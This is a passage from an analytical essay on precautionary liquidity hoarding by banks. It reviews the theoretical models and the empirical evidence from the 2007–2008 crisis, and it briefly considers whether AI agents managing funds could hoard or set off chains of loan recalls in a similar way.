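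A central bank can fully correct both problems, but only by holding and supplying so much cash that no banker finds it worthwhile to keep any. Gale and Yorulmazer call such a bank a lender of first resort. Its advantage is that it is large enough to change the market price, which no single banker can do. They don't assume that it can obtain cash more cheaply than bankers can. They are wary of the result, and mention the risk of inflation, losses on poor collateral, and the difficulty of withdrawing afterwards.

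Smaller measures, such as intervening only on day 1, help less. By the slides' formulas, the best such intervention would raise the share of spare cash that reaches the market from 36 to 46 percent, which would cut bankruptcies in the example from 5 to about 3. Pushing out all the spare cash would be a mistake, because every banker who sells cash on day 1 is more exposed on day 2. Gale and Yorulmazer also find that the gap between what bankers supply and what they should supply widens when needs on day 2 become more likely or more volatile.

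The two models lead to almost opposite advice about when a central bank should step in. Agents who fear being last in line mainly need a guarantee that whoever is last will get help, and earlier help is poor value. Bankers who expect to profit from a shortage don't have that fear, so the central bank has to change the price they expect. General injections of cash may also go into buffers instead of reaching the banks in trouble. Yorulmazer cites testimony from 2007 that getting £14 billion to the British bank Northern Rock through the market would have required injecting many billions more.

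The bankers in this model hoard even though they are not averse to risk. AI agents that only maximized their owners' average returns would do the same if they faced the same prices and contracts. The assumption that fits AI agents least well is that nobody can verify a need. An agent's unpaid bills may be much easier to check than a bank's private forecast, so contracts that depend on those bills might work. The assumption of total loss in bankruptcy is also extreme, although Gale and Yorulmazer think that relaxing it would not change the results much.

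### When one withdrawal forces the next

Hoarding can also spread among agents that do not calculate. *Complexity, Concentration and Contagion* (Gai, Haldane and Kapadia, 2011) models banks that follow a fixed rule of calling in their loans to other banks when they run short of cash. Those other banks lose part of their funding, and any that run short as a result call in their own loans.

Whether this contagion continues depends on how much each lender provides. Suppose each bank has total assets of 100, including 2 in cash or equally liquid assets, and borrows 15 from other banks without collateral. If a bank has five equal lenders, each provides 3. Losing one lender leaves the bank 1 short, so it calls in its loans, and the same happens to its borrowers. If it has ten equal lenders, each provides 1.5, which the bank can repay from its liquid assets, so the contagion stops.

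The general rule also covers loans against collateral. Lenders apply a haircut to collateral, which means that they lend less than its market value. If all banks are alike and each has $z$ lenders, hoarding spreads from one bank to all the others when

$$z < \frac{A^{IB}}{A^{L} + (1-h)A^{C} + A^{RR} - L^{R}}.$$

Here $A^{IB}$ is a bank's unsecured lending to other banks, which equals its unsecured borrowing from them. The denominator is the cash the bank can raise at once, which is its liquid assets $A^{L}$, plus its securities $A^{C}$ after a haircut of $h$, plus its secured lending $A^{RR}$, minus its existing secured borrowing $L^{R}$.

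In the main example, banks have already borrowed as much as their collateral allows, so the denominator is the 2 units of liquid assets and the threshold is 7.5 lenders. Gai and colleagues then raise the haircut from 10 to 20 percent. Each bank can borrow 1 unit less against its 10 units of securities, which uses up half of its liquid assets and doubles the threshold to 15. A bank with ten lenders was safe before the change and is now part of a chain that reaches every bank, although the liquidity it lost equals only 1 percent of its assets.

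Gai and colleagues test what happens when banks differ by simulating 250 banks in 1,000 random networks for each average number of lenders per bank. They push one bank into hoarding and count an episode as systemic if at least 10 percent of banks hoard as a result. Where links are spread fairly evenly, contagion is close to certain when the average is just below the threshold of 7.5 and becomes rarer above it. It can still happen at averages of up to about 20, because chance leaves some parts of a network more fragile than others. When contagion breaks out, it nearly always reaches every bank.

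Real lending networks are more concentrated, with a few banks that have far more links than the rest. When banks have few links on average, concentrated networks withstand a shock to a randomly chosen bank better than even networks do, because the shock usually hits a minor lender. But contagion remains possible in concentrated networks at a much higher average number of links than in even ones. If the shock hits the bank that lends to the most others, a systemic episode is almost certain across a very wide range of averages. In an even network, the choice of bank matters much less because no bank lends to many more others than the rest do.

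This affects where extra buffers help most. Raising every bank's liquid assets from 2 to 3.5 percent of its balance sheet makes contagion less common. Gai and colleagues get a better result with the same average buffer by requiring each bank to hold 2 percent plus a tenth of what it lends to other banks. The largest lenders then hold the largest buffers, so they are less likely to pass a shock on. Bigger individual buffers help in this model, though they cause the problem in the other two, because banks here hold the extra cash before the shock and spend it when funding disappears, instead of withholding it from others.

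The mechanism does not require fear. In Gai and colleagues' model, banks call in loans only because they need cash themselves, not because they doubt that borrowers will repay. The banks don't form expectations or maximize anything, so a simple program with the same rule would behave the same way.

The weakest part of the model is its rule that a bank that runs short calls in all of its loans to other banks, however small the gap. In the case with five lenders, each borrower of the first bank is only 1 unit short but withdraws 15. If it withdrew only 1 unit, split evenly among its five borrowers, each would lose 0.2 and could easily pay, and the chain would normally end there. Gai and colleagues defend full withdrawal by arguing that a bank that has lost some funding may expect to lose the rest and act at once. When they let banks withdraw only what they lack plus half of their remaining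 loans, systemic episodes become much rarer. With identical banks, that change would cut the threshold from 7.5 lenders to 3.75.

Two further assumptions make contagion more likely: banks cannot replace a lost loan, and cash they call in leaves the banking system, for example as idle reserves at the central bank. Allowing banks to find new lenders can make crises much less likely, according to related work that Gai and colleagues cite, but the tipping point remains.

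For AI agents, then, much depends on how they respond to a small shortfall. An agent that recalls only the missing amount causes little trouble for others, but one that recalls everything after any shortfall can start a chain of recalls. A developer could choose between these rules in advance. But if the agents work out their own responses, a cautious one may decide to recall everything because it is likely to lose more of its funding, which is the reason Gai and colleagues give.

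## Evidence that banks hoarded cash in 2007 and 2008

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from taking money out of three funds that held American mortgage securities. BNP Paribas (2007) said it could not value the funds because of a "complete evaporation of liquidity" in parts of the market. The funds held only about €2 billion, according to MercoPress' *Central banks inject funds to contain fears of global credit crunch* (2007). But that same day, 49 banks and other institutions borrowed €94.8 billion from the European Central Bank.

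Many banks had reason to worry about their cash because they had promised to lend to investment vehicles called conduits. A conduit bought mortgages and other long-term assets with money raised by selling asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that it had to keep renewing. The third-quarter issue of the Bank of England's *Markets and operations* (2007) puts the worldwide total of this debt at $1.48 trillion. Most conduits had a bank credit line for the full amount, so if investors stopped buying the paper, the bank had to provide the money. Investors did stop buying, and the total in the United States fell from about $1.2 trillion in August 2007 to about $850 billion by the end of the year, as Berrospide reports in *Bank Liquidity Hoarding and the Financial Crisis* (2013).

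Banks in Europe and the United States were also stuck with perhaps $450 billion of loans for corporate buyouts that they had meant to sell to investors. A bank in this position didn't know how much cash it would need, or when. By September 7, the interest rate on three-month sterling loans between banks had risen by about one percentage point relative to the overnight rates that traders expected over the same three months. People in the market told the Bank of England that the main cause was banks hoarding cash. Some of them may have preferred this explanation to the alternative, that banks doubted one another's solvency.

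The strain lasted through the winter. In mid-September the Bank of England announced emergency lending to Northern Rock, and over the following months UBS, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch reported losses of billions of dollars. The Bank of England's *Markets and operations* (2007) for the fourth quarter mentions "continued hoarding of liquidity by some banks" in November. The Bank's *Central Bank Measures to Address Elevated Pressures in Short-term Funding Markets* (2007) describes joint measures that five central banks announced on December 12. In March 2008 the American investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and JP Morgan agreed to buy it for $2 a share.

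### Ten British banks

Acharya and Merrouche looked for hoarding in the combined reserves of ten large British settlement banks at 5 a.m. each day from January 2007 to June 2008. Most of the roughly 400 banks in Britain made their large payments through a few settlement banks, which had accounts at the Bank of England.

British records suited this question better than American ones. The Bank of England paid interest on reserves, so banks had good reason to keep their spare cash there. It also let each bank set a target for its average balance about once a month, and this target is fairly direct evidence of how much the bank wanted to hold.

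After August 9, the ten banks' balances were about 30 percent higher than before. To date the increase, Acharya and Merrouche used a statistical test that tries every possible date for a lasting jump and keeps the ones that fit best. They found that balances rose by 24 percent around September 11, 2007, and by another 15.5 percent around March 13, 2008, as Bear Stearns was failing. The typical total went from a little over £9 billion to about £12 billion, and then to nearly £14 billion.

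The first jump came a month after the crisis began because banks could not reset their targets until September 6. By March, the Bank of England was letting balances move much further from target, so banks could react at once. The fall of Bear Stearns also cast doubt on banks' assumption that they could always borrow against good collateral, even if unsecured lending dried up.

Larger payments do not explain the banks' larger balances, because the value of payments hardly changed. The banks did change how they prepared for busy days, which they can partly predict from the calendar. Payments drop sharply on American holidays, for example. Before the crisis, settlement banks tended to start busy days with less cash than usual. After September 11 this tendency weakened or disappeared.

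Acharya and Merrouche write in their abstract that liquidity rose on days with many payments, which is stronger than their estimates support for the average bank. Before the crisis, banks held less liquidity on busy days. The change during the crisis offset between 63 and 108 percent of that tendency, depending on the version, so banks then held slightly less or about the same on busy days as on other days. The estimates do turn positive for the three banks with the most loans relative to their retail deposits.

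Those three banks were the most exposed to funding risk because they relied most on money borrowed in markets, which is usually less stable than deposits from ordinary customers. They raised their reserve targets soon after the crisis began. The three banks with the fewest loans relative to deposits waited until 2008 and then raised theirs by less. Acharya and Merrouche also measured weakness by total assets relative to retail deposits, the fall in a bank's share price, the riskiness of its assets, and the proportion of deposits that customers could withdraw on demand. Banks that were weaker by any of these measures except the last tended to increase their reserves more. We would expect this pattern if banks were insuring themselves, but with only three banks in each group, one unusual bank could account for much of it.

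### Why rates on secured loans matter

A bank may also end up with more cash because it can't find a borrower it trusts. Acharya and Merrouche use interest rates to distinguish this explanation from a bank's worry about its own funding.

In normal times, settlement banks that have more cash than they need lend out the surplus, which pushes overnight rates down toward the central bank's rate. Higher balances therefore go with lower rates. But if a bank has built up its balance because it may not be able to borrow tomorrow, it will lend the extra cash only at a rate that compensates it for the added risk, so higher balances should go with higher rates.

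Lenders also charge more when they doubt a borrower will repay, but mainly on unsecured loans. In the secured loans studied here, the borrower hands over British government bonds, which the lender can keep if the borrower fails. This protects the lender against counterparty risk, but it still can't use its cash until the borrower repays. If rates on both kinds of loan respond to lenders' balances in the same way, the likely reason is that lenders were worried about their own funding.

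Acharya and Merrouche found roughly that. Before the crisis, a 10 percent rise in the ten banks' combined balances went with a fall of about 1 basis point in both the secured and unsecured overnight rates. During the crisis, they estimated, the same rise went with an increase of about 0.2 basis points in the secured rate and 0.3 in the unsecured rate.

So the old negative link disappeared in both markets, which is good evidence that banks had stopped treating extra cash as surplus. The new positive link is tiny, and when Acharya and Merrouche measure balances relative to the banks' targets instead, the link stays slightly negative for secured loans. The published version, *Precautionary Hoarding of Liquidity and Interbank Markets* (2013), draws a firmer conclusion, that banks' demand for liquidity caused overnight rates to rise.

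The Bank of England's policy could also have produced a positive link between rates and balances. On September 5 it announced that it would supply extra reserves the following week if the secured overnight rate stayed unusually high, and it then did so. In that case high rates led to high balances, rather than the reverse. The comparison of secured and unsecured loans also has a weakness. A lender that holds government bonds can usually raise cash against them, so a lender worried only about its own funding should have been somewhat more willing to make secured loans.

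Comparing interest rates on loans between individual banks in the same month controls for central bank policy, which was the same for all lenders. Acharya and Merrouche used payment records to identify unsecured overnight loans among the ten banks. During the crisis, lenders with higher reserve targets relative to their payments charged more than other lenders in the same month. Borrowers with higher targets paid less, which suggests that the biggest hoarders were not simply the banks that others trusted least, since those banks should have paid more.

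This is probably the best evidence in the study that lenders were protecting themselves, but the effect is small. A lender whose target was one standard deviation higher charged an extra 1.3 basis points, or about £36 on an overnight loan of £100 million.

### A busy market and a growing pool

Some banks stopped lending to one another. Among the ten, the share of possible lender-borrower pairs that made no loans in a given month rose from about 20 percent before August 2007 to more than 30 percent afterwards. Over the same period, however, overnight lending in the sterling market grew by 45 percent for secured loans and 13 percent for unsecured ones. The overnight market therefore did not freeze, although the market for longer loans may have.

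The growth in overnight lending doesn't rule out hoarding, because part of it probably replaced longer loans. The Bank of England reports that overnight trading was active in August, while loans of a month or more became far fewer and smaller. A bank that lends overnight instead of for three months gets its cash back the next morning and can decide whether to lend it again. The borrower has to renew its loan every day, which adds to its funding risk. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that holding reserves is the extreme case of this shift, equivalent to a loan of no length at no interest. Banks' caution may therefore have done more damage in the market for three-month loans than in the overnight market that Acharya and Merrouche studied.

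The British case also does not fit well with the premise that the shared pool cannot grow. Under the Bank of England's rules, banks set their own reserve targets, and the central bank then supplied enough reserves to meet the combined target. On September 6, the banks in the scheme raised their combined target by only 6 percent, from £16.6 billion to £17.6 billion. A week later, the Bank of England offered extra reserves equal to 25 percent of that target, or £4.4 billion, and banks bid for more than that. The 24 percent jump around September 11 therefore partly reflects a decision by the central bank. The test cannot separate the two events, because its margin of error for the date runs from August 23 to September 18.

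The Bank of England offered the extra reserves because it suspected that banks had asked for too little. Each bank had to choose its reserve target without knowing the others' targets. If all of them asked for more, the Bank of England would supply it, market rates would probably fall, and holding reserves would become cheaper for everyone. But if only one bank asked for more, much of this benefit would go to other banks. The Bank of England called this a possible "co-ordination problem" and said it could not tell whether the problem had affected the targets.

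If the suspicion was right, the banks individually chose buffers that were too small, which is the opposite of hoarding. When the supply of cash expands on request, one bank's caution adds cash to the system and makes borrowing easier for the rest, but it does harm when the cash has to come from other banks. Both could have happened in Britain, because settlement banks could also build up their balances during the month by lending less to smaller banks. Acharya and Merrouche could not observe how each bank obtained its extra reserves.

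### Trapped cash in the United States

The American evidence shows in more detail how cash stops circulating. Ashcraft and colleagues compared about 700 banks using minute-by-minute balances at the Federal Reserve and records of payments between banks. They worked out from these data which payments were overnight loans.

The largest tenth of banks lent on about 85 percent of days and borrowed on about 75 percent. The smallest banks lent on about 20 percent of days and hardly ever borrowed. Even when they had far more cash than usual, only about 6 percent of them lent between 3 and 5 p.m., and they rarely lent after that. More than three quarters of the largest banks lent in the last 90 minutes of the day when their balances were unusually large, and about 65 percent did so even when their balances were unusually small. So by the end of the day, large banks were mostly trading with each other.

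The model behind the idea of contagious hoarding shows how large a buffer the large banks need as a result. Payments among large banks cancel out, so as a group they can lose cash late in the day only to small ones. Let $\bar P$ be the most they could lose, with every net flow between $-\bar P$ and $\bar P$ equally likely. If they hold $M$ after the afternoon's trading, they run short with probability $(\bar P - M)/2\bar P$. They choose $M$ so that

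$$\frac{\bar P - M}{2\bar P} = \frac{R^b}{R^w},$$

where $R^b$ is the central bank's target interest rate and $R^w$ is the cost of borrowing from the central bank in an emergency, including stigma.

Suppose the target rate is 4 percent, emergency borrowing costs the equivalent of 16 percent, and up to $10 billion could flow to small banks. The large banks then together hold $5 billion. On one day in four, more than $5 billion flows out, some large banks have to borrow from the central bank, and the overnight rate jumps to 16 percent. On the other three days, the large banks have spare cash and no one to lend it to, so the rate falls to zero. The end-of-day rate therefore averages 4 percent, which matches the target. If small banks also traded late, the cash would return to whoever was short, and the large banks would not need this buffer.

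Actual rates moved in a similar way, if less neatly. On many days during the crisis, the overnight rate fell close to zero at some point, and on many days it rose above the Federal Reserve's emergency lending rate. From August 9 to December 10, 2007, some rates in the last hour of trading were at times more than 400 basis points below target, and others were at times more than 100 above it. The Federal Reserve's supply of reserves could also have caused some of these swings. Ashcraft and colleagues note that it was trying to meet a large and uncertain rise in demand for reserves, and did so imperfectly. When it supplied too much or too little, rates would have swung even if every bank had been willing to lend.

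Reserves and lending rates give more direct evidence that banks became cautious in August 2007. Reserves beyond the legal requirement rose from $1–2 billion to about $9 billion, although they earned no interest at the time. Ashcraft and colleagues also measured reluctance to lend by comparing the rate charged by banks with unusually high reserves to the average rate over the previous 15 minutes. In August this measure reached its highest levels since their data began in 2002. It soon fell, but was still high by past standards in March 2008.

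American banks also had a good reason to hold more cash. In August 2007, payments averaged over $200 billion a day more than past patterns predicted, partly because conduits were drawing on their credit lines. In Britain payments barely changed, so a larger buffer suggests a change in attitude or in access to borrowing. In the United States, a larger buffer could also be a sensible response to greater risk, one that the banks might have agreed on together. The number of lenders per borrower hardly changed before the fall of 2008. Ashcraft and colleagues take this to suggest that volatile payments, rather than fear of default, explain most of the early reluctance to lend.

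The comparison between small and large banks cannot show how much of this was new, because it covers only a crisis year. Small banks may have kept large idle balances in quiet years as well, since they already had trouble borrowing late in the day before 2007.

### How much lending was lost

For people outside banking, hoarding matters mainly if it reduces loans to firms and households. Berrospide estimated this effect from the quarterly accounts of about 7,500 American banks between 2005 and 2009. Berrospide counted a bank as a hoarder if its average ratio of liquid assets to total assets was more than 3 percentage points higher from January 2008 to June 2009 than in the previous three years. Liquid assets here include securities as well as cash and overnight loans, so this category is much broader than reserves.

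About one bank in five was a hoarder, according to the averages Berrospide reports. Hoarders' lending grew by about 5 percent a year before the crisis and shrank slightly during it. Lending growth at other banks slowed from about 9 percent to about 7 percent.

This gap does not prove that hoarding reduced lending, since a bank whose customers stop asking for loans will also end up with more liquid assets. Berrospide therefore estimated each bank's loan growth, allowing for its earlier growth, its loan losses and the growth of the economy, to test whether hoarders cut lending more than other banks when markets came under stress. The measure of stress was the TED spread, which is the rate on three-month loans between banks minus the rate on US Treasury bills. Some versions of the estimate replace the hoarder label with the probability of hoarding predicted from a bank's characteristics, to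 reduce the risk of mistaking an effect of weak lending for its cause.

Between the second quarter of 2007 and the end of 2008, the TED spread rose by about 90 basis points and banks' annual loan growth fell by 12 percentage points. Berrospide attributes 3.4 of those points, more than a quarter of the fall, to precautionary hoarding.

This share may not apply to banks as a whole. The 3.4-point reduction is for hoarding banks, and the conclusion of Berrospide's paper limits the claim to them, although the abstract does not. Judging from the average bank sizes in the study, hoarders held very roughly a quarter of all bank assets. A loss of 3.4 points at those banks would lower total loan growth by about 1 point, less than a tenth of the fall.

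The size of the estimate is also uncertain. Berrospide reports elsewhere that a 10-basis-point rise in the measure of stress lowers hoarders' annual loan growth by 1.26 points. At that rate, a 90-basis-point rise would lower it by about 11 points instead of 3.4, and Berrospide doesn't explain the difference. The period also runs well past the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, when fear of default was much stronger, so the estimate isn't specific to the first year of the crisis.

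Berrospide argues that banks built up cash as a precaution, citing larger increases at banks with more reason to expect trouble. When the TED spread widened, cash holdings grew more at banks with larger unrealized losses on their securities, larger provisions for bad loans, and more unused credit lines. But losses also reduce a bank's capital, and a bank short of capital may lend less even if it does not fear running out of cash.

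Stulz, Taboada and van Dijk (2022), in *Why are Banks' Holdings of Liquid Assets So High?*, find that precaution cannot explain the size of banks' liquid asset holdings or how those holdings have changed over time. They propose that banks hold liquid assets when they run out of profitable loans to make. They study a much longer period, so they could be right even if many banks hoarded in 2007 and 2008.

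Berrospide also cites a $765 billion rise in banks' excess reserves over 2008 as a first sign of hoarding. This is weak evidence, because the Federal Reserve had created the reserves and, as Keister and McAndrews explained, banks as a group had almost no way to get rid of them.

### Different banks, different dates

The banks that built up cash in 2007 and 2008 were not especially similar, and they did not all do it at the same time. In Britain, the banks most dependent on market funding raised their cash targets within weeks, while the least dependent waited until the following year. In the United States, small and large banks held idle cash for different reasons. The argument about AI agents, by contrast, assumes that similar agents would raise their buffers at about the same time.

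Berrospide found that smaller banks and those with less capital began hoarding sooner, other things being equal. Large and small banks also faced different risks. The largest banks, unlike small ones, had promised credit to conduits, and they took most of the large losses on securities. Four out of five banks did not meet Berrospide's definition of a hoarder.

These banks depended on the same markets for cash, so trouble at some of them affected the others. Caution can therefore spread through a group of agents even if they are not built alike. The crisis is much weaker evidence about how similar agents would behave. Weak British banks hoarded before strong ones. Some large lenders had no apparent need to hoard for several months, and the delay gave the Bank of England time to change its rules. Agents that shared a model and a threshold for alarm might all start hoarding on the same morning.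 Or, if the threshold were as high as the strongest banks' seems to have been, none of them would have reacted in September 2007.

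## The rival explanation that lenders feared default

Banks may have kept their cash in 2007 and 2008 because they doubted that borrowers would repay, rather than because they feared running short themselves. They had reason to doubt it, since many banks held mortgage securities that nobody could value, and outsiders didn't know which banks held the worst. If fear of default was the main cause, the crisis is much weaker evidence about precautionary hoarding. Cautious AI agents whose owners could all pay their debts would have little reason to hoard as the banks did.

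### The days after Lehman failed

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday, September 15, 2008. Until then, many lenders had assumed that the government would not let a large bank fail. In *Stressed, Not Frozen* (2011), Afonso, Kovner and Schoar studied how lending changed in the federal funds market, where American banks lend each other reserves overnight without collateral.

They used payment records from April 2008 to February 2009 to identify loans between 376 lenders and 360 borrowers. They compared each bank with itself in quieter weeks, and tested whether the change depended on its share of bad loans, which customers had stopped repaying properly. If banks were hoarding, those with many bad loans should have lent less, and borrowers of every quality should have found it harder to get cash. If lenders feared default, borrowers with many bad loans should have received less or paid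 more.

Total lending held steady at around $200 billion a day, but the money went to different banks. On average, a bank borrowed 17 percent less that Monday than it usually did. Banks that normally borrowed heavily faced worse terms or lost access, while banks that used the market less seem to have borrowed more.

In their abstract, Afonso and colleagues report that large banks in poor condition paid 24 basis points more and borrowed 1 percent less. The 1 percent figure looks far too small. Their detailed estimates imply that each extra percentage point of bad loans went with a fall of about 39 percent in a large bank's borrowing that Monday, and elsewhere they describe these banks' borrowing as "drastically reduced." The rise in rates is less certain, because it is significant only at the 10 percent level and the relationship reverses on Tuesday. They conclude that rates did not respond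 consistently to borrowers' quality. Lenders mostly protected themselves by lending less to weak banks or refusing to lend to them at all.

Large banks with many bad loans were already borrowing less in the week before the bankruptcy, by about the same amount. This supports the idea that lenders feared default, but suggests they had become wary before Lehman failed.

Weak lenders, on the other hand, did not generally hold back. Large banks with more bad loans were more likely than usual to lend on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, each extra percentage point of bad loans was associated with about 8 percent more borrowers per lender. These banks may have wanted to look healthy, or to risk less on any one borrower. The smallest third of lenders lent about 18 percent less on Monday, and weak evidence suggests that those with more bad loans cut back further.

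Large banks' rates fell back to normal or lower around the time of the Federal Reserve's $85 billion loan to the insurer AIG, while small banks kept paying more. Afonso and colleagues infer that the rescue calmed fears of default because it implied that the government would save large institutions. The timing is not perfect, since large banks' rates had already fallen on Tuesday and the loan came after the market closed, but traders may have expected it.

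The federal funds market kept operating but doesn't seem to have grown to meet demand. Some banks had relied on repos, short-term loans against securities, and repo lenders had become much stricter. These banks should have needed more federal funds, but even those with few bad loans did not borrow more than other banks. Fear of default does not easily explain why sound banks could not replace their lost funding.

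Fourteen of the 360 borrowers used the Federal Reserve's emergency lending on Monday, and only five of those also borrowed in the market. Banks that used it tended to have poor profits, which suggests that healthy banks could still borrow in the market. But because emergency borrowing carries a stigma, a healthy bank that couldn't find a lender may have preferred not to borrow at all.

The test for hoarding compares weak lenders with strong ones, so it would miss an increase in caution that all lenders shared. This matters for AI agents because a thousand identical agents that all became cautious on the same morning would show no difference between weak and strong.

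### How distrust can lead to hoarding

Lenders that fear default can also hoard cash, even when they aren't worried about their own funding. *Liquidity hoarding and interbank market rates* (Heider, Hoerova and Holthausen, 2015) shows how this can happen when lenders cannot tell safe borrowers from risky ones. They have to charge everyone the same rate, so safe borrowers pay extra to cover losses on risky ones. If the rate gets too high, safe borrowers leave and raise cash by selling assets instead. Lenders then face only risky borrowers, and may prefer not to lend at all.

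The equations and most of the values in this example come from the 2010 version, *Liquidity Hoarding and Interbank Market Spreads*. About two thirds of banks are safe. Every bank owns assets that pay 1.5 if they succeed and too little to repay its loans if they fail. A safe bank can sell its assets early for 0.95, so raising 1 unit of cash this way costs it 1.5/0.95, or about 1.58, in lost payments. It will borrow 1 unit only if it has to repay no more than that. Suppose safe banks repay 98 percent of the time.

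| Chance that a risky bank repays | Who borrows | Repayment due per unit | Lender's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Safe and risky banks | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| 60%, if banks expect safe borrowers to stay | Safe and risky banks | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| 60%, if banks expect safe borrowers to leave | Risky banks only | 1.90 | 1.14 |
| 40% | Nobody | 2.43 | 0.97 |

In the last row, a lender would get back 0.97 on average for each unit it lent, so it does better to keep the cash. Risky banks would pay more than 2.43, because selling their own assets early would cost them even more. But the rate can't settle higher, because banks decide in advance how much cash to hold. If they expected lending to pay better, they would all hold more cash and compete to lend it.

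If lenders could recognize the safe banks, those banks could borrow at about 1.28 even in the last row, and the market would work. The hoarding therefore results from distrust, whereas in the precautionary account lenders hold back even from borrowers they trust. Hoarding of this kind also requires some banks to be in real trouble. In the last row, a risky bank's assets are worth only 0.6 on average.

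Heider and colleagues compare their model with three phases in the euro area. Before August 2007, three-month loans between banks cost only about 5 basis points more than expected overnight rates, and banks left almost no spare cash at the European Central Bank. For the next year the gap was much wider, but banks still left almost nothing there. The third phase began after the last weekend of September 2008, as several banks on both sides of the Atlantic failed or needed rescue. In the following week, banks left an average of more than €169 billion a day at the central bank, usually at a rate one percentage point below its policy rate, and overnight lending roughly halved.

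This sequence fits the model, but banks might also have become more worried about their own funding that weekend. The American evidence fits less well, because safe borrowers leave first in the model, whereas weakborrowers lost access after Lehman's failure. American lenders could apparently still tell many weak banks from strong ones.

### Holding cash to profit from others' trouble

Lenders may also hold back because they expect to gain more by buying a troubled bank's assets than by lending to it. Acharya, Gromb and Yorulmazer (2012) argue in *Imperfect Competition in the Interbank Market for Liquidity as a Rationale for Central Banking* that this can happen when only a few banks have spare cash, even if there is enough for everyone.

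Say a bank has made a business loan that needs 1 more unit of cash to survive. If the bank supplies the cash and supervises the loan properly, the loan is worth 1.6 on average. But the bank can promise a lender no more than 1.2, because it would stop supervising the loan if it kept less than 0.4 for itself. The only rival with spare cash can therefore earn at most 0.2 by lending. If the rival refuses, it can buy the loan for next to nothing and put in the cash itself. The loan is then worth only 1.3, because the rival knows the customer less well, but the rival still gains 0.3. So it refuses to lend, and the loan ends up worth 0.3 less than if the bank had kept it.

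The rival can do this only because the troubled bank has no alternative. If someone else would lend to it for an average repayment of 1.1, the bank could keep the loan and come out 0.5 ahead. It would not sell for less than that, and the rival would make more by lending.

Diamond and Rajan (2011), in *Fear of Fire Sales, Illiquidity Seeking, and Credit Freezes*, reach a similar result without market power. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that banks will soon have to sell assets in a hurry at a price $P_1$ for each dollar the assets will eventually pay. The most that a buyer with cash will pay for such an asset today is

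$$P_0 = \frac{1}{q/P_1 + (1-q)}.$$

With a 20 percent chance of a sale at half price, this comes to 83 cents. A dollar of cash has an expected value of $1.20, because it may soon buy two dollars' worth of assets. Its holder therefore wants a 20 percent return on any loan that ties up the money, even from a borrower who is certain to repay. An earlier version, *Fear of Fire Sales and the Credit Freeze* (2009), applies this to longer loans in particular, since an overnight lender can still take part in the sale.

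Diamond and Rajan also explain why troubled banks don't avoid the crisis by selling early. If the forced sale would bankrupt a bank, its owners lose everything if it happens. They therefore care only about the case without a forced sale, in which each asset they kept is worth a dollar instead of 83 cents.

The evidence that banks did this in 2007 and 2008 is thin. Bankers told Acharya and colleagues privately that some banks were saving cash to buy failing rivals cheaply, but they also mentioned precaution and uncertainty about borrowers. When JP Morgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns, its own shares rose 10 percent while most other financial shares fell, so investors seem to have thought the price was low. But that does not prove that JP Morgan had withheld loans to lower the price. It may simply have taken an opportunity, with the help of a Federal Reserve loan of up to $30 billion.

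Acharya and colleagues find an older and more suggestive case in the panic of 1907. The National Bank of Commerce stopped clearing payments for the Knickerbocker Trust Company, which set off a run on the trust company. National banks and trust companies competed fiercely in New York, and one suggestion is that the bank wanted to remove a rival.

### How far the studies conflict

Weak British banks built up cash while weak American banks kept lending, but these results don't necessarily conflict. Acharya and Merrouche measured how much cash banks held, using data that end in June 2008, before Lehman failed. Afonso and colleagues measured how much banks lent. A bank can increase both its cash and its lending for a while by selling securities or borrowing for longer terms.

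The two explanations are also compatible. When lenders fear default, borrowers face more funding risk and may hoard cash in response. The British banks that depended most on market funding had reason to build buffers because they expected other banks to distrust them. The extra cash at weak British banks is therefore evidence of precaution, but it doesn't show that distrust was unimportant.

Later work on the American market finds a role for both explanations. Copeland, in *The Federal Funds Market over the 2007-09 Crisis* (2019), used data from three large banks that both borrowed and lent federal funds. In a summary on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2020), Copeland reports that the banks' lending rate exceeded their borrowing rate by 11 basis points before the crisis, 26 from August 2007 and 118 after Lehman's bankruptcy. But in the year before the bankruptcy, 42 percent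 more money passed through these banks than before the crisis.

Copeland built a model of the market to explain both changes. In the model, the expected chance that a borrowing bank would default was 0.043 percent before the crisis, 0.333 percent from August 2007 and 2.24 percent after Lehman. The model also implies that the supply of cash to this market grew, and that the market would otherwise have frozen. Copeland attributes the growth to banks having fewer good places to put their money as other markets collapsed. The growth is evidence against hoarding in the overnight market, but cautious banks could also have moved cash there from longer loans, and three large banks may have attracted money that lenders withdrew from less trusted ones.

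Beltran, Bolotnyy and Klee (2015), in *Un-Networking*, traced who lent to whom between 1998 and 2012. They separated a core of banks that both borrowed and lent from the many smaller institutions that only lent to the core. The number of these smaller lenders fell by about a quarter between June 2007 and August 2008. Before September 2008, their daily lending to the core tended to fall by about $9 billion when the price of insurance against large banks' default doubled. Total lending did not respond clearly to either default risk or liquidity risk until later.

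Beltran and colleagues measured liquidity risk by how much banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve's emergency programs. When this borrowing rose, banks in the core lent less to each other. The measure is a poor test of hoarding, because a bank that borrows from the Federal Reserve has less need to borrow from other banks. Beltran and colleagues consider it impossible to separate liquidity risk from default risk completely, because a bank that others think may default loses funding, which makes default more likely. They also object to drawing conclusions from the day after Lehman's failure, because daily lending was volatile and most of the change in rates had reversed by the next day.

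The studies differ in what they could detect:

| Study | Market and period | Loans | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Merrouche | Britain, January 2007 to June 2008 | Overnight, secured and unsecured | Whether weak banks hold more cash and rates rise with lenders' balances | Signs of precaution, with small effects on rates |
| Afonso and colleagues | United States, April 2008 to February 2009 | Overnight, unsecured | Whether weak lenders lend less or weak borrowers receive less | Weak borrowers receive less |
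| Heider and colleagues | Euro area, January 2007 to April 2009 | Three-month and overnight, unsecured | Whether the order of events fits a model of distrust | It fits, but other causes could too |
| Copeland | United States, January 2006 to December 2008 | Federal funds | How far fear of default and supply each changed | Both rose |
| Beltran and colleagues | United States, mainly August 2004 to August 2012 | Overnight, unsecured | Whether lending falls with default risk or emergency borrowing | Both matter, mostly after Lehman |

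Most of this evidence comes from overnight loans, although banks cut back more on longer ones. Beltran and colleagues cite work by John Taylor and John Williams, who concluded that default risk explained much of the rise in the cost of longer loans and that liquidity concerns explained almost none. But Acharya and colleagues cite a study linking the Federal Reserve's auctions of loans to banks, which began in December 2007, to a total fall of 50 basis points in the three-month spread. If lenders had feared only default, the extra cash should not have helped so much unless it made default less likely.

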